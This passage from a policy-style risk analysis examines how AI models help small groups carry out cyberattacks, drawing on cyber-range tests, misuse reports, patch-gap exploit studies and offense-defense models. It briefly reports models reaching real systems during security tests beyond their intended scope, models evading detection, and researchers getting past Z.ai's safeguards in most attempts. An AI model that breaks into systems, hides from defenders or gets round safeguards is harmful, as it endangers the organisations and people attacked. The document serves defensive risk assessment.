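The Last Ones has no active defenders, and models face no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy is more realistic but still favors the attacker. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main gaps. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to what it detected. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. A network setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

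Having no one to respond to an attack probably matters most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, reports that in the company's own tests the model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52 per cent at avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. Models have become much better at breaking in but not much better at hiding, so a company whose staff watch the network at night might have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded against Zero Energy.

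Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict AISI's result. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". AISI's result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber. According to OpenAI, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The ranges do not show how often such an attack would succeed against a particular bank or power company.

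Real networks can also be easier to attack than a test range. Zero Energy was small and new, with none of the forgotten old machines that most organisations have. Many organisations also have nobody monitoring their networks at night. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, by accident or otherwise, mostly through basic means such as exposed passwords.

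### Who has used AI in real attacks

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which also contains the biological and missile cases described earlier, gives the best public account of small groups using AI to break into computers. The company found and stopped these operations between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attacker | Size | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking activist | One person | Broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, including political organisations, and put stolen personal data online |
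| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Loosely connected individuals | Over a terabyte from one technology company, and data from about 200 customers of another |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | A small team, two of them undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and took student and citizen records |
| Russian-speaking extortionists | Unknown | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, and demands of $1.5 million to $2.5 million |
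| Russian spies | Probably a state service | Targeted over 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from one |

The activist is the clearest example of AI replacing other people. Working alone, the activist used Claude to write the software, run the break-ins and build a search service that exposed the names of people linked to a political movement. About 140,000 of the stolen records included people's political opinions. The campaign ran for a month on access stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activist did not pay for the AI.

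Anthropic concludes that state groups now differ from criminals more in intent than in sophistication. The activist and the Russian spies did both run campaigns against many victims at once, but the conclusion is too strong. Anthropic saw only operations that used its models, and states presumably keep their most advanced work off an American company's servers. None of the cases resembles Stuxnet, which took years of planning and, by Lindsay's account, tests on real equipment.

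There is better evidence that the attackers were few than that they were unskilled. One of the Changsha students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. ShinyHunters was already known for huge data thefts. As with the biological cases, we can't tell how much of the damage these people would have done without Claude, though an AI system that does nearly all the work in a two- or three-hour break-in probably saved them a lot of labour.

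Anthropic says none of the operations depended on a technique entirely new to defenders, although it also says the activist used an undocumented flaw and the Changsha group found several. The NCSC has seen a similar pattern in Britain. In November 2026 it reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and partly blamed "cheap, capable open models" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses was new, that the tools were noisy and so easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

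In the earlier formula for expected harm, AI has probably raised the number of attempts and the share that succeed, but it may not have raised severity. Anthropic writes that automation lowers attackers' costs while leaving what they stand to gain largely unchanged.

### What defenders did with a head start

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026 but gave early access to some organisations, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

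Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal credit to the model and to Mozilla's own engineers, who had become much better at directing models and separating real bugs from false alarms. An organisation without such engineers would get less out of the same early access.

After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, send it out and get people to install it. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, so anyone who has not yet installed it may be in more danger than before. Security specialists call the time between a fix's release and its installation the patch gap.

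Epoch AI tested how well a small actor could use GLM-5.3 to exploit the patch gap in Firefox, the time between Mozilla publishing a fix and users receiving it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that the model produced a working attack for each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A user could have lost files and passwords just by visiting a web page.

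The $1,000 covers only the final attack. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first attack, though a group that had done the preparation could reuse it. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome without breaking in, although no provider's safeguards hindered them. They warn that a better open model might succeed.

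Closed models had shown the same ability earlier. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows fixes into working attacks. GLM-5.3's six out of six does not mean it was better, because a new Firefox version contains many fixes and an attacker needs only one to be useful. Only a few trusted organisations had a model that could do this in spring, but anyone could download one by autumn.

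Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow, and recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to deliver. This is difficult for open-source projects because they work in public.

### Software that does not update itself

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. If researchers found a critical flaw in it using a commercial model, an attacker might find the same flaw with the same model, so the fix would have to reach those websites quickly.

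Mozilla can update Firefox automatically for most users, but each website's owner or hosting company has to update PHP. Big organisations have staff who could take a site offline at short notice, but a dentist whose relative built the practice's website years ago may not know that it uses PHP.

### Who has no early access

OpenAI has tried to reach some of these people. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a six-month programme of credits, training and technical support, starting in the United States. It also covers power companies, local governments, charities and the volunteers who maintain free software. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If they received all $1bn, each would get $20,000, mostly as access to OpenAI's products, which would pay for a lot of AI use but very little of a network engineer's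 time.

Z.ai takes the opposite view, arguing in a report by Baptista and Chen that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced cyber tools, instead of depending on a few companies with closed models. Lambert and Hugging Face's chief executive have made similar points about openness. But Z.ai copied part of Anthropic's approach. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first.

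Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent bugs, but not to update the machines in a hospital. Z.ai also added safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience with Firefox is consistent with their finding.

Although open release gives the hospital the same tool as its attacker, the hospital has to find and repair every serious weakness without interrupting patients' care, while the attacker needs to find only one. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because defensive systems that act by themselves are not yet reliable enough. A defender's agent that crashes a server by mistake causes the harm it was supposed to prevent, whereas an attacker loses little if its agent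 makes the same mistake.

### Why the balance can shift

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, offers a reason for longer-term optimism. It models land invasions and attacks on flawed software, with attackers and defenders increasing their investment by the same proportion. In these models, extra investment helps the attacker when both sides are investing little, but helps the defender once both are investing a lot.

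A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender search independently and each find the same share. The attacker can use any flaw he finds unless the defender also finds it and the user installs the fix.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if users install every fix | Usable flaws if users install half |
|---|---|---|
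| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If users install every fix, the attacker does best when both sides find half of the flaws. When both find 99%, the defender has already fixed almost all of the flaws the attacker finds. Better AI on both sides would then eventually favour the defender, even without a head start.

In the last column, where users install only half of the fixes, the attacker gains from every improvement in AI, and the balance never turns in the defender's favor. The same advance could therefore make a self-updating browser safer and a rarely updated hospital system more vulnerable.

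The calculation leaves out two things that would change the result. Attackers and defenders increasingly search with similar models, which tend to find the same flaws. This helps defenders who search first, because they will have fixed much of what an attacker's model would find. But programmers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws, so the total never stays at 100.

Defenders are searching harder for flaws than before. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed over a thousand in October 2026, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). At the start of November, officials had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers using such flaws, though they expected one. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in attacks that used AI. Some of those may have replaced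 attacks that criminals would otherwise have carried out by hand, so the rise does not prove that the total number of attacks went up.

A thousand fixes in a month could mean that Linux is running out of flaws or that it has far more than anyone thought. If newer and stronger models began to find fewer serious flaws in code that older models had already searched, that would be better evidence that flaws are running out. Nobody has yet shown this for software in general.

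### Whether an attack could reach the catastrophe threshold

No deaths are known from the AI-assisted attacks described here, and deaths from cyberattacks of any kind are rare. After criminals disrupted a London blood-testing company in 2024, a hospital trust found that a delayed test result had contributed to one patient's death. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident.

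The financial threshold is much closer to being met. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that a 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the country's economy £1.9 billion, well over $1 billion. A loose criminal collective claimed responsibility. But most of that cost was lost production, and SB 53 counts only property damage. The law also covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and in Anthropic's cases people still chose the targets. Still, if the threshold is $1 billion of economic loss from any cause, a small group may have been able to cross it before AI could do much hacking.

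A state carried out the most expensive cyber attack so far. NotPetya, a program that spread between companies' computers in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, and the American and British governments blamed Russia's armed forces. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions, at least 20 times as much. A small group would most plausibly come closer to that through a flaw in software that nearly everybody uses, such as PHP, because one method would then work against millions of victims. Stealing data from 50 organisations one after another does far less damage in total.

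A cyber attack would have to cause physical effects to kill many people, such as a long power cut in winter or the failure of many hospitals at once. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The warning does not mean that the attackers will be small groups or that many people will die. Operators can often switch to manual control or restore a system from backups, so to kill many people an attacker would have to keep the damage going for longer than that takes. Zero Energy tested whether a model could take control of computers in an office-style network, but not whether it could operate industrial machinery or stop engineers from repairing it.

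The risk is lower still because most hostile actors want money or secrets, not destruction. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what they want. A criminal who caused a national emergency would attract heavy police attention without collecting a ransom. This argument, like the earlier one about terrorists, doesn't apply to the few who want destruction itself.

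The smallest actor capable of a cyber attack therefore depends heavily on the threshold of harm. For a billion dollars of economic loss, it may already be a small cell, and falling costs are making such an attack more feasible for an individual. For 50 deaths, it could conceivably be a small group with a good model, but nobody has demonstrated this. For thousands of deaths, it still appears to be a state. Nothing in the ranges or the real cases comes near Bostrom's threshold.

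### What carries over to biology

The speed at which small groups gained ability in cyber attack does not carry over directly to biology. A model that goes from failing every run to succeeding in every run can replace an attacker's whole team, because it can act on a network without anyone doing physical work. After an equally large improvement in biology, someone would still have to grow cells. In the Active Site trial, even people with a laboratory, materials and unfiltered models rarely completed all the steps.

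The warning about old test results does carry over to biology. AISI's hardest cyber range went unsolved until a new generation of models first made a serious attempt at it. AI could improve just as suddenly at the planning, design and troubleshooting in biological work, and results from mid-2025 models would give little sign of it beforehand.

Early access helps defenders much less in biology than in software. The roughly five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 gave defenders time to find thousands of software flaws, but that is less than half the time it took to get the first Covid-19 vaccines approved. A software company can test a repair in an afternoon and copy it to millions of machines for almost nothing, while a vaccine needs human trials, factories, and someone to give each injection.

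Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful result may not apply to biology either, because it depends on a stock of flaws that defenders can find and remove for good. Nobody can remove the human body's vulnerability to infection, and a vaccine usually protects against only one disease or a few related ones. The closest equivalents to secure software are the broad defences described earlier, such as masks and early detection of outbreaks.

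The patch gap has a close parallel in checks on DNA orders, though. A published study showing that certain checks do not work would help suppliers to improve them, but until they did, attackers could also learn from it which checks to get round. Researchers who test such controls with AI can follow the example of Ament and colleagues, who found a new flaw in Firefox, told Mozilla, and let it send out the repair before they published.

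The uneven installation of repairs in cyber also has a parallel in infectious disease. The best-defended organisations got stronger models and faster repairs, while those with old systems and no specialist staff mostly waited, and an attacker can choose which to target. An infectious disease can spread from the places with the weakest defences to everyone else, even if no attacker chooses those places.
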